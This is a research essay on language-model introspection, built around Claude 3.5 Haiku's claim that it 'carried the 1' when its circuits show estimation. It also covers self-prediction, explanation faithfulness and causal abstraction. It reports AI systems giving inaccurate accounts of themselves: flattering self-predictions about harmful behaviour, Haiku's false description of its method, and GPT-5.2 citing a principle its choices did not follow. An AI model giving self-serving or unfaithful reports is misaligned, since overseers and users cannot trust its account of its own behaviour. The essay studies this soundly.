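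The most direct test of the third prediction used the answers models gave after seeing the exact questions. Those answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar also found that the average of the other models' self-predictions did better than a model's own, at 0.35 compared with 0.24. That comparison is less fair, because averaging several predictions removes some of their random error.

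Generic answers would be unsurprising if all the models behaved alike, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each model's behaviour was specific to it:

specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. The share was only about 0.04 for the evaluation of which subjects a model finds hard, so there was almost nothing specific to each model to know. It reached about 0.97 on tests of whether models follow a company's policies while using tools. In those tests, however, the models saw only the beginning of a long interaction, so they may have failed because the rest was hard to foresee.

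Records of past behaviour didn't give the models an advantage either. When a model had its own results from other parts of an evaluation, its predictions had a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4 using the same record. Self-reports from the largest models were no more accurate than those from smaller ones, although the uncertainty was too great to rule out a small improvement.

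Naming the model made its answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

A small part of the answers may have been specific to the model. After the researchers accounted for the average behaviour of the other models, predictions based on the exact questions still correlated at 0.12 with a model's behaviour. Some of that correlation could come from reading the questions well, which wouldn't require self-knowledge.

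Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text, and that neither pretraining nor preference training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. Lindsey and colleagues propose something similar, but about individual computations rather than tendencies. A tendency to give in to a fifth of objections exists only across many conversations, and no single forward pass represents it, whereas Haiku's estimate of a sum is present in the pass that produces the answer. A model could therefore be ignorant of its tendencies and still have information about how it added.

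### Training a model on its own mechanisms

If models describe themselves badly because training doesn't connect descriptions to mechanisms, they should improve when it does. Pres and colleagues propose an objective of the form

ordinary objective + λ × consistency

where the second term scores a self-description together with the behaviour it describes, and λ sets how much this matters.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used interpretability methods to find the correct answers to questions about a target model, then trained other models, called explainers, to give those answers. Some explainers started as copies of the target.

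One task was to describe what kind of text activates a feature. In another, the explainer had to predict how the target's output would change if researchers replaced some of its activations. The last used multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as "Hint: A", and asked how the target's answer would change without the hint. The table shows how often explainers gave exactly the right description of Qwen3-8B:

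| Explainer | Replacing activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted only 8.6 percent of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen questions for which the answer did change about half the time. The large improvement after training fits Lindsey and colleagues' account. Qwen3-8B could learn to give accurate descriptions, but its ordinary training hadn't taught it to.

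*Can LLMs Introspect?* attributes the advantage over Llama-3.1-8B to the architecture rather than to a model's special access to its own workings. The explainers received activations from the target as input. A copy of the target already works with vectors of this kind, while a different model first has to learn to read them.

The feature descriptions support this objection. When Llama-3.1-8B was the target, an automated judge scored the descriptions written by a copy of the same model at 76.2 out of 100. Descriptions by the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and those by a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 after the researchers trained a mapping from the target's activations to those of the 70B model. An explainer therefore needed activations similar to the target's to score well, and being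 the same model gave no further advantage on this measure.

The objection is weaker for the hint task, because the explainer reads only text there. A copy of Qwen3-8B could have worked out what it would answer if the hint were absent, whereas Llama-3.1-8B had to learn what Qwen3-8B tends to answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* discusses this possibility, called *self-simulation*, in connection with an earlier experiment in which models predicted their own outputs. Self-simulation gives a model an advantage over an outsider, but it needn't reveal anything about how the model reaches its answers. For example, Haiku could correctly predict that it would answer 95 without being able to report how it would add.

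These objections concern how the explainers succeeded, and their descriptions are useful even if they succeeded for a mundane reason. Li and colleagues acknowledge a different limit. They trained only the explainer, not the target model, so a trained copy of Qwen3-8B describes the model as it was before training.

Blandfort and Pawar ran into the same problem when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved. The improvement didn't transfer broadly to other evaluations.

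Other training of this kind has transferred better. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned artificial preferences from examples of choices. Further training on accurate reports of these preferences raised the correlation between the models' reports and their choices from about 0.5 to about 0.75 on kinds of choice that were not in the reporting examples. For preferences the models already had, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini.

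### Explanations that help to predict behaviour

Ordinary models' explanations can also be informative without any special training. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. Another model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will decide about a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

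gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, it removes a third of the errors, so the gain is 33 percent.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. To find out whether it mattered who wrote the explanation, they replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They did this for the three strongest models in each family:

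| Family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanation was better than another model's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the table shows that another model's explanation provided roughly 90 percent of the gain, so most of what made the explanations useful was not specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar found something similar with predictions of behaviour.

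The remaining difference is evidence against the strongest version of the account, in which a model's explanation contains nothing specific to that model. Some of the difference could come from reasoning that a model wrote before it answered, though the Gemma models wrote none and still did slightly better with their own explanations. The researchers also varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first, and an explanation given first could have influenced the answer.

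An explanation can also mislead an observer. Mayne and colleagues found that all five of their predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in about 6 to 15 percent of cases. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

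A prediction can be wrong even when the explanation was good. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this randomness would limit even a perfect predictor to a gain of 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B. They measured a gain of 35.6 percent, so randomness accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100 percent.

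Mayne and colleagues examined versions of the open model Olmo 3 from different stages of training and found signs that post-training made its explanations more faithful. If so, explanations can improve even though raters can't see the model's circuits, perhaps because an explanation that raters find sensible can also fit the model's decisions.

The measure is limited, though, as a test of whether a model describes its mechanism correctly. An observer who read Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 would correctly predict that it answers 65 to 46 + 19, but would have predicted the same without the claim. The test would therefore show no improvement in prediction and wouldn't reveal that the claim was false. In the medical cases, a model could accurately report that age influenced its decision without describing how it combined age with the other information.

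### Training models to use different algorithms

A more decisive experiment would vary the algorithm and keep the answers the same. Researchers could make two copies of a model and train one to add by carrying and the other by combining an estimate with the last digit. They would then ask both how they had got 95:

| If descriptions depend on | The copy that carries | The copy that estimates |
|---|---|---|
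| Training text alone | "I carried the 1" | "I carried the 1" |
| The mechanism | "I carried the 1" | "I estimated the total" |

Only the copy that estimates can distinguish the two possibilities.

Researchers might create these copies by training certain layers to represent a carry in one copy and an estimate in the other. Training on correct answers wouldn't be enough, because both algorithms produce the same answers. To confirm the result, the researchers would have to remove the carry, which should change the answer from 95 to 85 in the first copy but not in the second. They would also have to keep descriptions of any method out of the training examples and check that the copies could still explain other things normally.

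If the copy that estimates reported estimating, it might only be recalling a fact about itself that it learned in training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* makes the same point about the artificial preferences. Researchers could check by temporarily switching its algorithm, without further training, and asking it again.

A brief search found no published version of this experiment. The closest is by Atkinson and colleagues, who trained models to make choices with random preferences and then asked about those preferences. Before this training, the reports of all but the smallest Qwen3 model matched their choices better than chance. The researchers suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports, which would be the same kind of agreement as in the preeclampsia case.

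Random preferences removed that shared source. All the models learned to make the intended choices, but their reports no longer matched those choices, and in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters the correlation became negative. The account by Lindsey and colleagues predicts this result. However, the reports of the 32-billion-parameter model recovered with more training on choices alone. Of two Gemma 4 models, only the larger, with 31 billion parameters, gave accurate reports.

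A connection between what a model does and what it reports can therefore develop without anyone training for it, at least in some larger models. This may be harder when the model is reporting how it adds. The preferences concerned attributes such as price and noise, which have ordinary names and appeared in the training examples. But an estimate of 36 + 59 appears nowhere in the text, so the model would have to describe something it had only computed.

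## Self-descriptions taken from popular accounts of language models

Language models are trained on text that includes explanations of how language models work, and their descriptions of themselves often resemble those explanations. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a guide for chatbot users, describes a model as learning statistical patterns from text and using them to generate one word after another. A model quoted in *AI and World Models* (2026) wrote that it could "process language, recognize patterns, and generate responses". The preprint *Explaining arithmetic failure in LLMs* (2026) reports an interview in which a model described its arithmetic as producing plausible linguistic patterns.

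*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes popular accounts of these models as folk theories. A slogan such as "just autocomplete" names a real feature of language models and treats it as a complete explanation. Lin writes about people who reason this way, but a model that repeats the slogan about itself passes on the same mistake.

### Where the phrases come from

Some of the best-documented stock phrases are about consciousness rather than computation. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, asked several models what direct subjective experience there was, if any. GPT-4o began its denial with "As an AI language model" and Gemini 2.0 Flash with "As a large language model". Without any preamble, neither model claimed experience in 50 trials. After instructions to keep focusing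 on its own focus, GPT-4o claimed experience in every trial and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 66 percent. The answer therefore depends heavily on the prompt, but the change doesn't show which answer was false, because the instructions may have changed something inside the models.

*Who Put the I in AI?* traces the stock denial of consciousness to the example dialogues used for fine-tuning after pretraining. The denial was common in these dialogues and almost absent from the far larger pretraining text. For the open model OLMo 2, pretraining covered about 4 trillion tokens and supervised fine-tuning about 0.6 billion, or 0.015 percent as many. Fine-tuning made it normal for the model to speak as an AI, and preference training then suppressed its claims to be conscious. Even so, the finished model described an ordinary human day when asked for its own diary. When asked to write as a fictional AI, it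 described life as an AI in 12 of 25 entries.

These results come from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and they seem to conflict with Blandfort and Pawar's suggestion that models get their shared picture of AI assistants from pretraining. Both could be right if models learn the ideas from articles about AI and learn from the dialogues to state them in the first person. Counting how often "I only predict the next word" and similar statements appear at each stage of training would test this.

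Developers also decide how their models should see themselves. Anthropic says that its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is part of training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. In it, Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude might be conscious. The Decoder reported that Anthropic also uses the constitution to call sophisticated models "a genuinely novel kind of entity" and to ask Claude not to see itself as a science-fiction android or a digital human. If Claude now describes itself as a novel kind of entity, it may be right, but its agreement with the constitution is not independent evidence. Guidance on how Claude should describe its method of doing arithmetic would create the same problem.

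### "I only predict the next word"

The claim that a language model predicts the next word is close to true of its output, which appears one token at a time. The word "predict" fits best during pretraining. Lin points out that later training changes the same weights, so an assistant's probabilities also reflect which replies its developers favoured.

The statement says very little about how the model arrives at those probabilities. The chain rule gives the probability of any text as a product with one factor for each token:

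p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Text can come out one word at a time however it was composed. A poet who composes a whole couplet in her head and then dictates it also produces it one word at a time.

The word "only" suggests a stronger claim, perhaps that a model goes straight from the words it has read to the next one. The Dallas circuit contradicts this, because Claude 3.5 Haiku represented Texas on the way to "Austin", and replacing that representation with one of California changed the answer to "Sacramento". But Haiku represented Texas while choosing the next word, so the result doesn't show whether a model prepares anything for later in the sentence.

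Rhyming is a better test of that belief. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to write most of the line before looking for a rhyme.

The researchers then suppressed these features and switched on one for "green". This changed the predicted last word of the line only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added either "rabbit" or "green" in the same way, and Haiku ended its line with the added word 70 percent of the time. The rest of the line changed too. Haiku had originally followed a line about moonlight with one ending in "the peaceful night", but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Suppressing "rabbit" in the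 first poem also changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit".

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling this planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and the representation must also cause it to write words that lead up to that word (backward planning). Haiku meets both conditions when it writes its couplet. A model reading "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin" and later write it because of that representation, but this would not be backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

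Hanna and Ameisen also tested a much shorter plan. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", a model has to anticipate "accountant". Of five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing features for the planned noun made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many failures. A model may therefore need to choose a later word before it can predict the next one well.

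The evidence for longer plans in open models is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen3 models rhymed more than half of their couplets and often identified a rhyme in advance, but seldom planned far ahead. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan at the line break. In the most direct test, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

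Jacopin says this limits where the Haiku result applies but does not refute it. The small models may not plan, or they may store the plan at another token. *What's the plan?* (2026), which covers models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, also intervenes at the last word of the first line. Jacopin notes that the paper's interventions did shift the rhymes.

The claim that nothing is prepared ahead is false for Haiku, at least in the poems where the interventions worked. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan. The claim might be roughly true for a very small model writing a couplet. Both models could produce this same self-description, and a user couldn't tell from it which one had planned the rhyme.

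### "I match patterns" and "I do not really calculate"

"I match patterns" is hard to test because almost every mechanism fits it. Haiku's lookup feature for 6 and 9 responds to a pattern in the last digits of two numbers. A circuit that carries the 1 also responds to a pattern, namely a column that sums to 10 or more.

"I do not really calculate" is more specific, but whether it is true depends on what counts as calculating. If calculating means applying an exact procedure that works for numbers of any length, as a computer program can, the statement may well be true of many models. But if the statement means that the answer doesn't come from operations on the numbers, it is false of Haiku and of the open models whose addition researchers have traced. Even if Haiku remembers that 6 + 9 ends in 5, it can still be adding, since pupils also add using remembered single-digit sums.

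*Explaining arithmetic failure in LLMs* uses a model's statements as evidence about its mechanism. In what they call a metacognitive interview, the researchers asked "a state-of-the-art LLM" why it fails at calculation. The model distinguished clearly between simulating arithmetic and computing it. The preprint presents its findings as support for the view that models fail because their architecture was never designed to calculate.

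A model trained on popular accounts of AI would probably give this explanation whatever its circuits were doing, so the interview provides little evidence about those circuits. Wrong answers don't show that a model isn't calculating either, because a calculation can go wrong. For example, if Haiku estimated 36 + 59 as 88 instead of 92, it would combine this with a last digit of 5 and answer 85.

The preprint also argues that written steps help by making token prediction slower and more structured, not by enabling calculation. But if a model writes that 6 + 9 is 15 and the rest of its working depends on the 15, it is both predicting tokens and calculating with them.

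Haiku, meanwhile, claimed to have calculated, saying that it had added the ones and carried the 1. The account a model gives may depend on the question. "How did you get that?" sounds like a teacher asking about a particular sum, whereas a question about why language models fail at arithmetic sounds like the start of an article about AI. Researchers could test this by asking one model both questions about the same sum. If it said that it had carried the 1 and also that it had done no calculation, at least one answer would be false.

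### Ratings that follow a tool's description

The wording of a prompt can also supply a self-description. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (March 2026), Szeider gave four models a task they could not complete. They had to submit data to a checker that rejected every submission for a new reason. With each action, a model also had to describe its state in a few words and rate its discomfort from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

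In some runs the models had an extra tool that claimed to clear internal caches and reset them to a neutral state, although it had no effect on the task. In others the extra tool only reported that the system was working normally. Szeider compared a model's rating when it used the tool with its rating at the next action:

| Model | Change after the "reset" tool | Change after the status tool |
|---|---|---|
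| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

In one case, Opus went from "frustrated" with a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" with a rating of 3, though it was no closer to finishing the task. No model completed the task in any of the study's 200 runs.

The models chose when to use the tools, so they may have used the reset when their ratings were unusually high and would have fallen anyway. The status tool is only a partial check on this, because models may have used it at different moments, and the comparison for Opus is based on only 10 uses.

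Szeider also tested plainer wording for the reset tool. When only the tool's response was made plainer, the average drop stayed about the same, at 1.29 points. When only the description was made plainer, the drop disappeared for GPT-5.1 and shrank by more than half for Grok, but the change made no difference for Gemini. Szeider concludes that the description is the main cause. The plainer description still promised "a fresh start", so it was not entirely neutral.

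In another version, the instructions told models to ignore such language and base their ratings only on whether their submissions succeeded. Ratings from Gemini and Grok still fell after the reset. Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

The state of the task stayed the same, so the ratings are a poor guide to progress on it. But Szeider acknowledges that the description may have changed the models' internal processing, and that the ratings may have reflected this change correctly. Similarly, a patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may really be in less pain. Nobody examined the activations to check whether the ratings were accurate about the models' processing.

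Researchers could run a similar test on addition, where they can check the mechanism. They could state in an open model's prompt that it has an "estimation module", ask it to add two numbers and explain how it got the answer, and trace its circuits to confirm that it still adds in the same way. If its explanation now described estimating, the explanation would have followed the wording of the prompt.

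### True descriptions that are not introspective

A learned description can also be correct, as when a transformer calls itself a transformer because it was trained to. But such a description isn't grounded, because it doesn't depend on the fact it describes. A network with a different architecture, trained on the same dialogues, would also call itself a transformer, even though that would be false.

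*Who Put the I in AI?* applies a similar requirement to claims about consciousness and concludes that denials produced by training are no better as evidence than affirmations produced by training. Similarly, when a model describes how it does arithmetic, "I do not really calculate" is not more reliable than "I carried the 1" just because it sounds more modest.

Some reports do seem to be grounded in the model's internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the experimenter inserted the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20 percent of the time, even under the best settings, but they could not have identified it from general knowledge of language models. They may have invented other details, such as the thought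 seeming "overly intense".

### When a general theory is the best account available

One defense of learned descriptions is that a model may have nothing better. Most people know from books that their heart has four chambers, and they aren't making it up when they say so. If a model can't observe how it adds, a theory of how language models work might likewise be its best source.

How well popular accounts describe a particular model depends on how similar models are in the relevant respect. Blandfort and Pawar had models predict which exam subjects AI agents in general find hard. Models barely differ in this, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with a model's own results. For two evaluations of following policies, where models differ much more, the correlations were −0.09 and 0.02, though the interactions in those evaluations were also harder to predict.

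Models could have a better general theory than they do. Across all the evaluations, these general predictions had an average correlation of 0.28, while averaging the measured behaviour of other models gave 0.53.

Interpretability research could improve what models say about addition in the same way. A model that had learned about the Haiku study could reply that it can't observe its own method, but that researchers found a similar model estimating the sum and working out the last digit separately. This answer would be more useful than the schoolbook explanation and would tell the user where the information came from, though it could still be wrong if the model answering adds differently.

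It would also make later experiments harder to interpret. Haiku came out before the study of its circuits, so it could not have learned about its method from that paper. If a newer Claude model said it had estimated the total, it might be repeating what it had read about Haiku, so even a correct description of this unusual method would be weak evidence of introspection.

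## When a description of a computation counts as wrong

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1, but researchers found no carrying step in its circuits. The statement is false only if it was a claim about how Haiku reached that answer. People explain sums in the same words, but few mean to describe what went on in their heads.

### Three levels of description

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The *computational* level describes what the system computes, the *algorithmic* level describes the procedure it uses, and the *implementational* level describes the machinery that carries out the procedure. For example, a pupil and a computer can both add 36 and 59, but the pupil adds columns of decimal digits using neurons, while the computer adds in binary using transistors, so they are the same only at the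 computational level.

A match at that level doesn't establish a match at a lower level. Critics had raised this point about using language models to study how people process sentences, and Futrell and Mahowald (2026) discuss it in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* It also applies to sums, since Haiku and the pupil may have used different methods even though both answer 95.

Most of Haiku's reply belongs to the algorithmic level, because it names steps, intermediate values and an order, and none of it concerns implementation. The attribution graph is harder to place, because a single feature in a particular layer is part of the implementation, but the groups that researchers label "the sum is near 92" and "the sum ends in 5" work like steps in an algorithm. The reply and the grouped graph can therefore contradict each other, since they describe the same level.

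### The reply clause by clause

| What Haiku wrote | What the graph contains |
|---|---|
| "I added the ones (6+9=15)" | A lookup feature for 6 and 9, which leads to "the sum ends in 5" |
| "carried the 1" | No counterpart |
| "then added the tens (3+5+1=9)" | No sum of tens digits, but an estimate from something near 36 and something near 60 |
| "resulting in 95" | The answer |

The first clause is partly right because Haiku does combine a 6 with a 9. In the graph, however, this leads to a final digit of 5, not to 15. The difference matters because the pupil needs the 1 in 15 for the next step, and the sum isn't used that way in the graph.

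*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) draws this distinction for a tool that translates a model's activations into English. The tool checks a translation by converting it back into activations and comparing them with the originals. Šekrst and Geld argue that a translation can pass this check because it contains enough information to identify the activations, even if it wrongly describes what they do. Likewise, "6+9=15" would help a reader find the lookup feature in Haiku's graph but mislead them about its role.

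The third clause depends on the second, since 3 + 5 is 8 without the carried 1. It also begins with "then", but in the graph the estimate and the last digit develop in parallel. The reply is less accurate than a count of its clauses, which would make it half right, suggests, because the carry connects the ones to the tens in the schoolbook method.

### Charitable readings

A teacher who asks "How did you get that?" may only want a justification, to see that the pupil knows why 95 is right. Haiku's reply is entirely correct as a justification. Someone who guessed 95 and then checked it by carrying could give the same justification, but they would be wrong to say that they got the answer by carrying.

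Philosophers of science have terms for this difference. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, distinguish *how-possibly* explanations, which show how something could come about, from *how-actually* explanations, which identify the mechanism that produced it. One of their examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of symbol move around a grid. Each symbol moves only if less than a certain share of its neighbours, perhaps a third, are of its own kind, and segregated areas still form. The model shows that segregation can arise without strong prejudice, but not how any real city became segregated.

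The carry reply correctly explains how 95 could be reached. If the user wanted a method to follow, it was also the most useful answer. But Haiku wrote it in the first person and the past tense, so most readers would take it as an account of what happened. Lindsey and colleagues could have reduced the ambiguity by asking Haiku for the steps it had actually taken, even if a teacher would recommend different ones.

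Haiku's account is also not excused by the fact that people can't describe their neurons, because it gets the procedure wrong. The comparison with people would be a good reply to a complaint that Haiku had left out its features and layers. But a pupil who says they carried the 1 is right without knowing any neuroscience, because they did write down a 5 and carry a 1.

"Carried the 1" doesn't describe a procedure if it only means that the tens digit came out one higher than 3 + 5. In that loose sense, Haiku's two pathways together could be said to amount to carrying, because the estimate covers the whole sum and so already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9. But the phrase would then be true of every method that gets the right answer, including looking up 36 + 59 in a memorised table.

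### Procedures and their mistakes

What separates one procedure from another, when both give 95, is what would have happened if something had gone wrong. The two methods for 36 + 59 are

carrying: answer = 10 × (3 + 5 + carry) + 5

estimating: answer = the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate

An estimate of 92 gives 95. An estimate below 90 gives 85, and one above 100 gives 105. Forgetting the carry also gives 85, so a single wrong answer of 85 couldn't show which method a model had used. A second sum helps:

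| Sum | The carry goes missing | The estimate is over 5 too low | The estimate is over 5 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 = 95 | 85 | 85 | 105 |
| 32 + 43 = 75 | no carry to lose | 65 | 85 |

A model that sometimes omits the carry should give answers that are 10 too low only on sums with a carry, while a model that estimates should be off by 10 in both directions, with or without a carry. If its estimates were unbiased and had a standard deviation of 2.5, about 4.6 percent of its answers would be off by 10, roughly half of them too low.

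Haiku made no mistakes on the two-digit sums researchers gave it, so data on natural errors must come from other models and harder sums.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the errors affected a single digit, often not the last. Errors of 10 fit either method. An error of exactly 100 is harder to explain with one rough estimate, because an estimate that far out would usually get the tens digit wrong too. Llama was also about equally likely to misjudge which of two numbers was larger whichever digit they differed in. A model that relied on approximate size should have the most trouble when only the ones digits differ. These results count against Haiku's method in Llama 3 8B, but they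 don't distinguish a lost carry from a fault in a separate circuit for one digit.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested several models on much longer sums. The models added two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums at each length. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were *close carries*, in which the model either carried from a column that came to 9 or failed to carry from one that came to 10. For example, an answer of thirty-something to 10 + 19 or twenty-something to 11 + 19 would be a close carry. Other carrying errors were much rarer.

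A pupil who sometimes forgot to carry would do so whether the column came to 10 or to 16. The concentration of errors at 9 and 10 fits the proposal by Wen and colleagues that a model estimates a continuous carry potential and rounds it down. A column that comes to 9 gives a potential between 0.9 and 1, and one that comes to 10 gives a potential between 1 and 1.1, so a little noise can push either across 1 and change the carry. A column that comes to 16 gives at least 1.6, which a little noise won't push below 1. If this is right, "I carried the 1" would be closer to the truth for such a model than for Haiku, although the model would have used an estimate to determine whether to carry.

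None of this transfers directly to 36 + 59, because the sums in *AI-rithmetic* took many forward passes and we can't identify a circuit from an error pattern. Some errors also fit neither method. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the two numbers, as if one had been shifted a few columns to the left. GPT-5 did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which Bie and colleagues connect to its tokens, which hold up to three digits. In one condition of *Tokenization counts* (2024), a model always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, and its errors generally didn't depend on the number of carries. The paper takes this regularity as a sign of some underlying algorithm, but not a textbook one.

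### Matching interventions

Researchers can change a model's intermediate values and see what answer follows, without waiting for the model to make mistakes. In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined when a simple causal model counts as an abstraction of a more detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) proposes this idea as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, where it gives a standard for saying that a network implements an algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as variables that depend on one another, such as the sum of the ones, the carry and the tens digit, then maps each variable to some part of the network's activations.

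To test the map, the researcher runs the algorithm on one input but gives a variable the value it would have on another input. The researcher makes the same exchange in the network, using the activations assigned to that variable. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if the two always produce the same output. In practice the match is seldom perfect, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the usual measure of how close it comes:

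accuracy = exchanges with matching results / exchanges tested

Here is what each method predicts when a value from 31 + 42 goes into the run on 36 + 59:

| Method | Value exchanged | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying | sum of the ones: 3 instead of 15 | 83 |
| Carrying | carry: 0 instead of 1 | 85 |
| Estimating | last digit: 3 instead of 5 | 93 |
| Estimating | estimate: near 73 instead of near 92 | 75 |

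The published experiments on Haiku suppress groups of features or swap a few of them, so they don't provide an accuracy over many swaps. The transplants between digit circuits in Llama and OLMo came closer to providing one, and they often, but far from always, produced exactly the predicted number. A description can therefore be partly right, and calling it simply true or false would hide that.

### When several algorithms pass

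A network might pass the test for more than one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is true and that the two aren't both true. Another is to check separately for each of the two combinations in which only one input is true.

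Researchers tested two candidate algorithms on a neural network. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their variables to the neurons. Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of perfect matches across networks from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't leave a single explanation either.

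If carrying and estimating both passed on Haiku, this test could not show that the carry reply was false. Both passing seems less likely for addition than it would be for XOR. XOR has only four possible inputs, so many algorithms give the same results in every test a researcher can run. Two-digit addition has 10,000 inputs, and the two methods predict different answers after an exchange. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained a network on more tasks at once, at least up to four tasks. They caution that their toy networks may not resemble language models, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to show why.

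They also consider whether a correct description has to be the only one. Classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which use different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results, and physicists accept both. Someone who only wants to predict and control a model could likewise accept two algorithms that pass every test. This wouldn't justify the carry reply, because carrying and estimating make different predictions. The reply is false if the carry method fails the tests, even if several other methods pass.

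### Maps that do the work themselves

But whether the carry method fails depends on which maps researchers allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm matches any network if there is no limit on the map. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output has some activations that produce it. A sufficiently complicated map could then identify the numbers being added from the activations and work out the carry itself. It could also choose new activations that produce whatever answer the carry method predicts, so the test would show only that the map can add.

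One demonstration used language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and a task that requires completing a sentence with the right person's name. Complicated maps still reached 100 percent accuracy. By this standard, if a random network reported that it had carried the 1 when adding, the report could count as true.

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations or other linear maps of the activations. Sutter and colleagues agree that their result doesn't arise under a linear restriction, but they worry that the restriction assumes networks store information linearly. If a model stored its carry in some other form, a linear map would miss it, and researchers would call a true description false.

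*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this as a question of which operations on a network should count as evidence. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can do so. This makes the linear restriction reasonable for now, but the support is weaker than it sounds because researchers mostly search with linear methods.

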